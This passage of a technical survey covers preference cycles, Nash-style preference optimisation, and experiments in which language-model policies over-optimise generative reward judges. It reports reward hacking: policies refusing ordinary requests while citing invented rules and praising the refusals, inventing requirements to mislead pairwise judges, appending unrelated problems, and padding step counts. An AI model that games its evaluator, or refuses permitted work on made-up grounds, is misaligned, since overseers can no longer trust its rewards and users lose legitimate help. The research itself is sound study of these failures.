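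The paradox can fully explain a cycle only if the majorities are small enough. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so across a population the three majorities can add up to at most 200%, an average of two thirds. The majorities in the 70% cycle add up to 210%, so differences in taste can't fully explain it. Some of the people, or some of the judge's verdicts, must be inconsistent.

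### Repairing the ranking

One response to a cycle is to find the ranking that respects as many votes as possible, which is Kemeny's rule. Suppose a judge compares each pair eight times and votes 7–1 for A over B, 6–2 for B over C, and 5–3 for C over A. Three answers have six possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Votes respected, out of 24 |
|---|---:|
| A, B, C | 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 |
| C, A, B | 5 + 7 + 2 = 14 |
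| B, C, A | 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 |
| A, C, B | 3 + 2 + 7 = 12 |
| B, A, C | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| C, B, A | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 |

The selected ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts only the weakest majority, the 5–3 vote for C over A. Reversing that result gives A two wins, B one and C none, so GRPO assigns them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Without this reversal, each answer would have one win and an advantage of zero.

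Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, as eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 ways. In their RRC method, Wang and colleagues use a shortcut that starts with the most lopsided votes. They place A above B, then B above C. This puts A above C, so they ignore the vote between A and C.

Ranking by vote share is simpler still. A has 10 of its 16 possible votes, while B and C have 7 each. This also puts A first, but it leaves B and C tied even though the judge chose B over C six times out of eight.

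The evidence that repair improves training is modest. At Alibaba, Liu and colleagues removed verdicts that conflicted with an approximate overall ranking before computing GRPO rewards. Over five runs, the trained policies averaged 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, against 51.6% with ordinary win rates. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Removing a random verdict from each cycle also gave 51.6%, so any benefit depends on which verdict is removed. Gupta and Kumar tested whether repair brought judges' rankings closer to human ones. Agreement improved for one judge, worsened for another and stayed the same for two, but there were few cycles to repair.

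### Looking for a policy that no other beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives up the single ranking. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, a preference model compares them, and each policy tries to win as often as possible. The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

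Since both sides have the same options, the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, wins at least half the time against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. If one answer beats every other answer by a majority, the solution is always to give that answer, even if the other answers form a cycle.

In the 70% cycle, no such answer exists. A policy that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. The solution is to write each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes A, this policy wins

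$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) = 0.5$$

where the terms are for writing A, B and C. By symmetry, the result is the same against B or C, so no opponent can win more than half the time.

Finding this solution by training is harder than checking it. If a policy mostly writes A, training shifts it towards C, which beats A. It then shifts towards B, which beats C, and back towards A, which beats B. The average of all the policies during training approaches the solution, but the latest policy can keep circling it. Using the average would require storing many copies of a large model.

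The 2023 method adds KL penalties to the game and trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The latest policy then converges, but to the solution of the penalised game, which may be some distance from the solution of the original game. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty but updates the reference periodically. The policy trains against a fixed copy of itself, which is also the reference for the KL penalty. After a set number of steps, the current policy replaces the copy and a new round begins. In theory, if each round comes close enough to its own solution, the policies from successive rounds converge to the solution of the original game.

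Later work addresses other obstacles. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that the latest policy can reach the original solution without a penalty, provided some solution gives every possible answer a positive probability. That condition is hard to meet in language, where many possible answers are nonsense. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a lack of exploration as another obstacle. Its method encourages the policy to try different answers, and beat the RLHF and Nash baselines it was tested against on Llama 3 8B.

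### What the Nash experiments show

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a policy trained with the 2023 method beat one trained with ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation task.

The gains from Magnetic Preference Optimization look larger but come from a weaker comparison. After three rounds of safety training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model beat its own starting point in 79.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and lost 9.6%. Without self-play, it won 30.1% and lost 15.7%. This supports changing the opponent during training, since a policy can learn tricks that work only against a fixed opponent. On a set of general benchmarks, four rounds raised a Llama 3 8B model's average from 33.2 to just 34.0.

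The most recent test is of Direct Nash Optimization, which repeatedly samples answers, builds preference pairs from them and trains on the pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of the method and ran it for three rounds. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o supplied example answers, rated the candidates and judged the final test, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, Llama 3.1 8B's gain was 62% as large.

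In this version, the rater gives each answer a score, and the program builds pairs from answers whose scores differ enough. Scores can never form a cycle, so these gains can't come from handling cycles better. They are better evidence for the benefit of training repeatedly on the policy's own answers, mixed with those of a stronger model. In separate runs, leaving out the stronger model's answers or the pairs from earlier rounds lowered results by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical method lacks the theory's guarantees.

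None of these experiments isolates the benefit of representing cycles. Doing so would require training two policies on the same comparisons with the same procedure, one using a general preference model and the other using scores, and reporting results separately for prompts with cycles.

### When a cycle is noise and when it is information

Repairing contradictory comparisons can lead to a very different policy from Nash learning. Suppose A beats B by 7–1, B beats C by 6–2 and C beats A by 5–3. Kemeny's rule ranks C last. If the vote shares are taken as true probabilities, the Nash policy outputs C half the time, A a third of the time and B a sixth of the time. C gets the largest share because it beats A, which would otherwise dominate.

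That makes the 5–3 vote very important, but eight votes are too few to rely on. A judge with no preference between C and A would give C at least five of the eight votes 36% of the time. If two of C's five votes had gone to A instead, A would beat both rivals and the Nash solution would be to write A every time. The developer should collect more votes, in both orders, before building a policy around such a cycle. If the cycle disappears, it was noise, and repairing it or using vote shares is the better choice. *Voting with the Graph* assumes that cycles mostly come from random errors. This is reasonable for a single judge applying one standard, but the paper's training results don't prove it.

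A cycle that persists when comparisons are repeated may still be an error, because the judge might consistently compare A with B on accuracy, B with C on tone, and C with A on length. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, which reduced order conflicts by 16% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking by 11%. If the question has a correct answer, the rubric should include it, because there is no reason for a policy to alternate between right and wrong answers.

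A cycle, in which response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, is informative when voters want different things and each voter's choices are consistent. To check this, the developer has to ask the same people about all three pairs and keep their votes separate. Pooled votes can rule out differences in taste as the only explanation if the three majorities add up to well over 200%, but a lower total doesn't prove that each voter is consistent.

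Even then, a Nash policy only spreads dissatisfaction evenly among users. In the compound-interest example, it would give each user their favourite explanation a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. If the system can ask whether the user wants a formula, an example or a story, it can give everyone their first choice, and the cycle no longer matters.

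## Whether generative judges can be over-optimised: the training experiments

The 2022 measurements of over-optimisation used scalar reward models. A generative judge may be harder to over-optimise because it can use everything a language model has learned when it reads an answer, and a reasoning judge can identify padding or evasion before giving its verdict. Since 2025, several groups have trained policies against generative judges and reported how answer quality changed.

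### Reports of training without reward hacking

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance make the boldest claim. They reward the policy for beating an anchor answer, and write that their pairwise judge was robust enough for the policy to reach a relatively large KL divergence without reward hacking. They therefore set the KL penalty coefficient to only 0.001.

Their results offer little support for this. They don't report how far the policy moved or plot reward against an independent measure of quality. They also didn't train a policy to the same KL divergence with an ordinary scalar model, which would show whether the pairwise judge made the difference. A low coefficient also doesn't show that the judge is robust. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used the same coefficient in *ScalePRM*, and some of their policies earned perfect rewards for useless answers within 100 steps.

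Xu and colleagues report that their 70-billion-parameter policy finished with a score of 51.1 on internal reasoning tests, compared with 48.7 for one trained with a scalar model and standard PPO. They attribute the gain mainly to less reward hacking. But the pairwise judge was also more accurate in tests with a smaller base model, choosing the right answer in 69.5% of pairs like those it was trained on, against 65.8% for the scalar model. Greater accuracy could produce the same gain with no change in hacking.

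Their theoretical argument, that the learning signal shrinks once an answer easily beats its anchor, is more interesting. If the probability $P$ of beating the anchor follows the usual S-shaped curve, one extra unit of score adds roughly

$$P(1-P)$$

to the reward. That is 0.25 when the answer and the anchor are level, but only 0.01 when the answer already wins 99% of the time. The reward can never exceed 1, whereas a scalar score has no such ceiling.

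The ceiling on win probability weakens the incentive to push a trick further, but not the incentive to adopt it. If a trick raises an answer's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.99, it adds 0.39 to the reward, almost as much as the 0.40 a perfect answer could add. Pushing the trick further could then add at most 0.01.

Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far one update can move the policy:

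$$\text{KL} \lesssim \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[A^2]\, \big(\text{Tr}\, F\big)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $A$ is the advantage, and $F$ is a matrix that describes how strongly the policy's output depends on its weights. Smaller advantages lower the limit, but the limit applies to a single update. Thousands of small updates in the same direction can still change a policy a great deal.

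*CE-RM* (2026) provides better evidence, because its developers tracked the policy on three separate evaluations during training. A 4-billion-parameter pointwise judge supplied the rewards for an 8-billion-parameter policy, which improved steadily over 250 GRPO steps. However, 250 steps may be too few to reveal over-optimisation, since in the longest experiment with a gold evaluator the most effective exploit appeared only after 700 steps or more.

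### Policies that misled the gold evaluator

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran that experiment, repeating the 2022 design with generative judges. Their gold evaluator was the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. They used its scores for about 164,000 answers to general requests to train judges from the Qwen3 family. The answer-only judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion, and first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before being trained with GRPO.

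Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps and without a KL penalty. The gold evaluator scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts but had no direct influence on the rewards.

Training against answer-only judges reproduced the 2022 pattern. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their gold scores rose for a while and then fell sharply. This happened with every size of judge, and neither a KL penalty nor a written rubric prevented it.

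With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the rewards also approached the maximum, but the gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. Agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed test set would not have predicted this difference, because the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 0.88, slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 0.86.

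The Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused ordinary requests, cited invented rules that forbade them, and added text praising its own refusals. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it wrote no essay, but gpt-oss-120b still rated the response favourably. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

After seeing answers in early trials that were crafted to win a high score, the researchers had already instructed the gold evaluator to look for such answers and mark them down. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy, without success.

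The late jump in gold scores therefore probably came when the strategy became common. The slower gains before it could have been genuine, but the gold score can't be used to tell, because refusals also scored well on it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 hard prompts, mostly on software and maths. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The table shows the style-adjusted results alongside those of some leading models of 2025.

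| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

The pairwise policy scores almost the same as o3. Without the style adjustment, it scores 99.2% and 97.2%, well ahead of every other model tested. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting model matters too.

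The pairwise runs used 8-billion-parameter judges and win-rate rewards. The answer-only judge matched the gold evaluator's choice in 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge in 94.8%. As before, training with the answer-only judge made the policy do worse with the gold evaluator, while training with the reasoning judge made it do better by manipulating the evaluator.

The policy exploited the pairwise judge by adding invented requirements to the user's request and meeting them in its own answer, which made the other answer appear to fall short. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. This exploit should work less well against a pointwise judge, which doesn't see a competing answer. Comparing answers side by side helps a judge notice small differences, but it also lets one answer influence how the judge reads the other.

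The Llama policy could learn to manipulate its judge without the deliberate intent that Gao and colleagues had warned about. Among millions of sampled answers, a few will happen to influence the judge, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of manipulation from inflating a surface feature such as length. They expect to see more of it as policies become more capable and are trained harder. An 8-billion-parameter model misled GPT-4.1, which suggests that hard training may be enough even when the policy is small.

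Another experiment helps to explain the rising gold scores. Reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly less than the judges trained on that reasoning. But the policies trained with these GRPO-only judges got high rewards and poor gold scores, like those trained with answer-only judges.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold evaluator's reasoning is essential for an effective judge. But the judges may also have learned the evaluator's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so that responses the judge wrongly scored highly also scored highly with the evaluator. A judge trained without the reasoning would have different weaknesses, and tricks that exploit them would not work on the evaluator. This explanation is an inference and can't be the full one. GPT-4.1 supplied nothing to the judges' training and still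 gave the strategy high scores, so some weaknesses must be common to many language models. Imitation also wasn't enough to keep gold scores high, since they eventually fell even with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less than with the answer-only version.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reached nearly the opposite ranking in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied short stories and used only models from the Qwen3 family. Their gold evaluator, trained on Reddit votes for 21,000 pairs of stories, was itself an answer-only judge. They used its labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitation, and the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO.

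The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO for about 460 steps. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and pairs were dropped if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the policy also wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold evaluator compared these across snapshots and policies.

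The results of those comparisons became Elo ratings, which are used in chess and express the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 300-point lead means winning 85%.

The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator's labels at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings:

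| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, or a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. All eight intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. They don't cover variation between training runs, because each setting had one run for each kind of judge.

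Some of these runs clearly show over-optimisation. When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Under the gold evaluator, the final policy would lose to the step-320 policy 85% of the time. It also ended slightly below a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had never seen the gold labels, although it had been well ahead ten steps earlier.

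Policies trained against the answer-only judges also declined, losing an average of 60 points between the peak and the end of the run, compared with 130 for those trained against the reasoning judges. Both figures overstate the decline because the peak is the highest of many noisy ratings, so even a flat curve would appear to fall.

Why might a more accurate judge train a worse policy? Raychev and colleagues point out that the effect of a mistake depends on the pair. Let $\Delta$ be how strongly the policy favours the better story, relative to the reference model. With a correct verdict, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. With a wrong one it is $-\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and the difference between them is exactly

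$$\beta\Delta$$

Each wrong verdict therefore pushes the policy towards the worse story, and the direction and strength of that push differ from pair to pair, so two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time can change the policy in quite different ways. The accuracy figures also come from stories written by people, while in training the judges compare stories written by a policy that keeps changing. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and did not measure it.

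The more serious doubt is whether the higher-rated stories were better. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A person reading the stories in sequence would notice the repetition by about the third, but the judge can't because it sees only two stories for one prompt at a time.

Raychev and colleagues also had another model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the two kinds of policy at their peaks, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 42% to 63%). They call this result inconclusive, and it does not show which policy is better.

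The other model's verdicts suggest that the answer-only policy's advantage is smaller than the gold ratings imply. Under the gold ratings, that policy should win about 69% of comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 82% in the one with 14-billion-parameter judges. The other model chose it in 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), and chance alone is unlikely to explain either shortfall. Much of the lead therefore seems to reflect preferences particular to the gold evaluator. This check is limited, however, because the other model was another answer-only Qwen3 model and saw each pair in only one order.

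### Maths, where a program can check the result

Both studies rely on a language model to judge quality. For maths problems, a program can instead compare the final number with the known answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on grade-school word problems. The reward came from the probability that an off-the-shelf judge would answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. The judge had no reference answer and wrote no reasoning.

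The table shows some of the twelve combinations of policy and judge, along with control runs in which the reward was based on the known answers. Accuracy is the share of 200 new problems for which the policy's most likely answer was correct.

| Policy | Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 (%) | Accuracy, start → step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B judge | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |
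| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B judge | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| 0.5B | Known answers | – | 33 → 32 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B judge | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| 1.5B | Known answers | – | 61 → 65 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not rise detectably in any of the twelve. The largest average gain in accuracy at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error.

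Control runs trained the policies on the known answers instead of the judges' rewards. In a larger test on 500 problems, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training recipe could therefore improve this policy, but the judges' rewards did not. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points from the known answers (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of improvement under the 3-billion-parameter judge may have nothing to do with the judge. The fall from 33% to 25% is harder to explain without the judge, since the control run ended at 32%.

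Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge gave the answer a score of 0.82. Wang notes that this differs from the classic pattern of over-optimisation, in which quality rises before it falls. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the beginning, and training led the policies to produce more of them.

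Accuracy on training samples is a poor measure of what the policy has learned. It rose in eleven of the twelve combinations, for example from 24% to 39% for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge. But the policy had mostly become more consistent, which raised the accuracy of answers sampled at random, as they are in training. By step 50 of that run, randomly sampled answers to new problems were 13 points more accurate, while the accuracy of the policy's single most likely answer had risen by 0.4 points. The same thing happened early in the control runs, so it is not a sign of exploitation.

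Wang's judges were easy to exploit because they weren't trained for the task and didn't reason. Rahman and colleagues trained three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter base model: an answer-only judge, a judge that marks each step as correct or incorrect before its verdict, and a reasoning judge that also explains each mark. A 32-billion-parameter model produced the labels by checking every solution 16 times without seeing the known answer. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, trained with GRPO.

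At first, the policy learned to exploit all three judges. It attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge assessed the appended problem and gave full marks. The two judges that checked individual solution steps were giving near-perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell to almost zero. The answer-only judge was not exploited until about step 400. Written reasoning did not prevent this, because the judge reasoned carefully about the appended problem instead of the given one.

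The remedy was a simple program that gave no reward unless the output had exactly one final answer and nothing after it. With that rule in place, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did best, averaging 41.1% accuracy on three competition-maths tests, compared with 34.0% for the step-marking judge and 33.5% for the answer-only judge. A policy rewarded for matching the known answers reached 38%. The reasoning judge's policy beat that one on all six tests that Rahman and colleagues ran, with 16 sampled answers per problem. One possible reason is that checking only the final number also rewards solutions that reach it by faulty steps.

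Static accuracy was again misleading. The reasoning judge scored 65.7 on a benchmark for finding the first faulty step in a solution, and the step-marking judge scored 67.5.

Rewarding individual steps led to other exploits. In one version, the reward combined the share of steps marked correct with the final verdict:

$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot \text{verdict}$$

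A solution with a wrong result and four correct steps out of five earns a reward of 0.32. If the policy splits each correct step into four trivial ones, 16 of 17 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.38, although the solution is no better. During training, one solution grew from 19 steps to 39 in this way. Another version of the reward divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which led the policy to put the entire solution into a single step.

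Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding whichever answer was most common among the policy's own attempts, instead of using a trained judge. For 150 steps this worked about as well as rewarding matches to the known answers, but then the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Liu and colleagues obtained higher gold scores with reasoning judges, Raychev and colleagues with answer-only judges. The designs differ in so many ways that the two results don't strictly contradict each other:

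| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Stories | Maths |
| Measure of quality | Reasoning model | Answer-only model | Known answers |
| Reasoning judge learned from | Gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts | Another model's reasoning |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO |
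| Higher measured quality with | Reasoning judges | Answer-only judges, in 7 of 8 settings | Reasoning judge |

The first two studies agree where their designs overlap. In the story experiments, the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO alone and had no reasoning from the gold evaluator to learn from, because that evaluator writes none. The closest match in the Meta study is the reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, and the gold evaluator's scores for policies trained with those judges also fell. The apparent conflict therefore comes from the judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b, whose policies scored well with the gold evaluator because they learned to mislead it.

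The gold evaluator that reasons also gave its highest ratings to policies trained by judges that had copied its reasoning, while the answer-only gold evaluator gave its highest ratings to policies trained by answer-only judges. A plausible explanation, which neither group has tested, is that judges of the same kind make similar mistakes, so a policy that exploits one judge's mistakes loses less when another of that kind rates it. Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility, that fine-tuned judges fall back on their original models' preferences when they read unfamiliar text. If so, their answer-only judges and gold evaluator might agree for reasons unrelated to good writing.

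This explanation leaves open why answer-only judges failed badly at Meta but lost only 60 points on average in the story experiments. The training algorithm and the length of the runs may account for some of the difference. Online DPO ties the policy to its reference model through $\beta$, whereas the main Meta runs had no KL penalty, and the story runs were much shorter. Comparing answers in pairs does not prevent failure by itself, because the pairwise answer-only judge at Meta failed too.

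The task probably matters as well. Some general requests should be refused, and Meta instructed its judge to consider harmlessness, so the judge could reward an unwarranted refusal as good behaviour. Story requests gave it no such reason to reward a refusal, and the story policies drifted towards a template instead.

All of this is inferred from differences between whole designs. A direct test would have both kinds of gold evaluator and human raters score the same policies. For now, the maths experiment is the best evidence that reasoning can improve the reward itself, because no language model decided what counted as correct and all the judges shared a base model and a training method. But even in that experiment, the reasoning judge had an advantage, because it learned from a larger model's explanations as well as its marks.

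### Scalar and generative judges on the same data

None of these experiments included a scalar reward model trained on the same labels, so they can't show whether generative judges resist over-optimisation better than scalar ones. A few other projects compare the two directly, with modest results.

In the RRC project, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model and a generative judge from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same preference data. The generative judge was much better at ranking answers, but using its probabilities as rewards improved the policy only marginally more than using the scalar model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training, which teaches it to pick the winner rather than measure quality. Counting wins works better than using the probability, which fits that explanation.

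*SHE* (2025) compares scalar and generative reward models in a system that judges whether products match a shopper's search. On a 0–100 scale combining precision and completeness, the model scored 77.04 with basic GRPO, 77.31 with a scalar reward model added and 77.66 with a generative one. The generative model's lead over the scalar one is 0.35 points, on a task much narrower than answering general requests. ByteDance also compared its pairwise judge with a scalar model, but it changed the training algorithm too.

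These comparisons measure the quality of the finished policy. A judge that produces a better policy could still be exploited sooner in a longer run. The refusals at Meta, for example, began to increase the reward only after several hundred steps of apparently healthy training.

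## Choosing, monitoring and stopping a training run

A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether a run is going well, because the reward also rises when the policy exploits the judge. The developer therefore has to test the judge beforehand, measure quality separately during the run, and save enough snapshots of the policy to go back to the best one.

### Testing the judge before the run

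The judge with the highest static accuracy may not train the best policy. In the story experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps during its own training, then trained policies with the saved versions. The judge's accuracy rose throughout, from 59.7% to 82.3% at step 300, but the version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300. Without repeated runs, the difference between those two policies could be due to chance. They also cite earlier work in which static accuracy predicted the trained policy's quality poorly, including Kim and colleagues' *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025).

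Static accuracy still helps rule out bad judges. Before any training, a reasoning judge of this size agreed with the gold evaluator on only about 60% of pairs. The policy trained with it peaked at 542 Elo, compared with 803 for the policy trained with the fully trained judge. A 20-point gap in accuracy is large enough to justify rejecting a judge, but a 3-point gap is not.

Testing a judge on the policy's own answers before training helps predict how thoroughly the policy will exploit it. Before training his maths policies, Wang measured how often each judge rated a correct solution by the policy above a wrong one. Across twelve combinations of policy and judge, this rate correlated at −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14) with how thoroughly the policy later exploited the judge. The test is far from precise. With the smaller policy, judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 families, all with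 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83, but later in training they accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the policy's wrong answers. Wang also looked for a better predictor among eight other statistics, but a blind test of the most promising one on new judges was inconclusive.

General benchmarks can be even less informative. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 373 decisions by a shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A judge had to pick the better response both before and after the order of the two was swapped, so random guessing would score 25%. Two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges scored 29% and 48%, though they had averaged about 81% on three general benchmarks.

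A developer should therefore sample a few hundred pairs of answers from the policy, have people label them, and run each candidate judge on every pair in both orders. The developer can then use each of the best two or three judges to train a policy in a short trial run, though this catches only exploits that spread quickly. Most of Wang's judges were accepting many more wrong answers within 50 steps, but the refusals that misled gpt-oss-120b took 700 steps or more to spread.

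### What has and has not made judges harder to exploit

Larger judges usually help, but the benefit is limited. In the Meta experiments, Liu and colleagues found that larger answer-only judges delayed exploitation and raised peak quality, but every policy trained with one eventually declined. In the story experiments, the best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy was the largest answer-only one, with 14 billion parameters. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, with a peak of 1507 compared with 1451.

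*RANGER* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off for an agent that searches graphs of linked information. Replacing a 24-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one made the trained agent worse than an existing baseline, while a 128-billion-parameter judge improved the agent only slightly. The smallest judge also gave the highest rewards, so high rewards early in a run don't necessarily mean that training is going well.

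Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning. With the 43-token judge, the policies' rewards rose fastest and their gold scores suffered most. Gold scores were better with the 200-token judge and best with the 982-token judge. But policies trained with judges like the 982-token one earned their highest gold scores by misleading the gold evaluator, so the ranking doesn't show that longer reasoning leads to better answers.

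**Rubrics.** Liu and colleagues also had the gold evaluator write a rubric for each request and gave the rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. The judge's agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 0.42 to 0.61 without training and from 0.88 to 0.90 with training, but the policies still exploited the judge.

With an answer-only judge of the same size, Liu and colleagues tried KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold score showed the same pattern of exploitation each time. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a project on answering questions from retrieved documents, explains why no weight removes a shortcut. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, whatever earned the reward $R$. Suppose a genuine improvement and a trick each add 1 to the reward. Relative to an ordinary answer, both become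 7.4 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 2.7 times as likely if $\beta$ is 1, so a heavier penalty weakens the improvement as much as the trick.

In the story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, weaker regularisation generally led to a higher peak gold rating. As they lowered $\beta$ in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak rating rose from 357 to 1122, though 0.02 slightly beat 0.01. These runs lasted about 260 steps, so the weaker setting may simply have let the policy learn faster, and a longer run might have ended differently.

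**Several judges.** *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that earlier work found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, partly because their members share errors. In the paper's own experiments, when judges were uncertain about the same things, the trained policy learned to refuse, and using a jury didn't prevent this. Adding a judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the others.

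**Updating the judge.** Liu and colleagues suggest training the judge on adversarial answers and revising its prompt as new exploits appear, but they didn't test an updated judge in a training run. Labelling some of the policy's latest answers and retraining the judge on them is a sensible precaution, but its benefit here hasn't been measured.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also trained their scalar model with a regression objective, predicting numerical ratings, and it held up better when they used it to select answers. That result doesn't cover reinforcement learning against a generative judge. In the closest evidence for that case, policies still exploited the Meta judges trained only with the squared-error reward.

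For questions with one correct answer, the judge can solve the problem without seeing the policy's solution, and a program can then compare the two answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy on grade-school maths. When the reward came from a judge that saw the policy's solutions, the share it accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed near 24%. When the judge solved the problems without seeing those solutions, only about 0.5% of wrong answers passed, before and after training. This prevented the policy from gaining reward by making wrong answers more convincing, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

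### When a penalty creates a new problem

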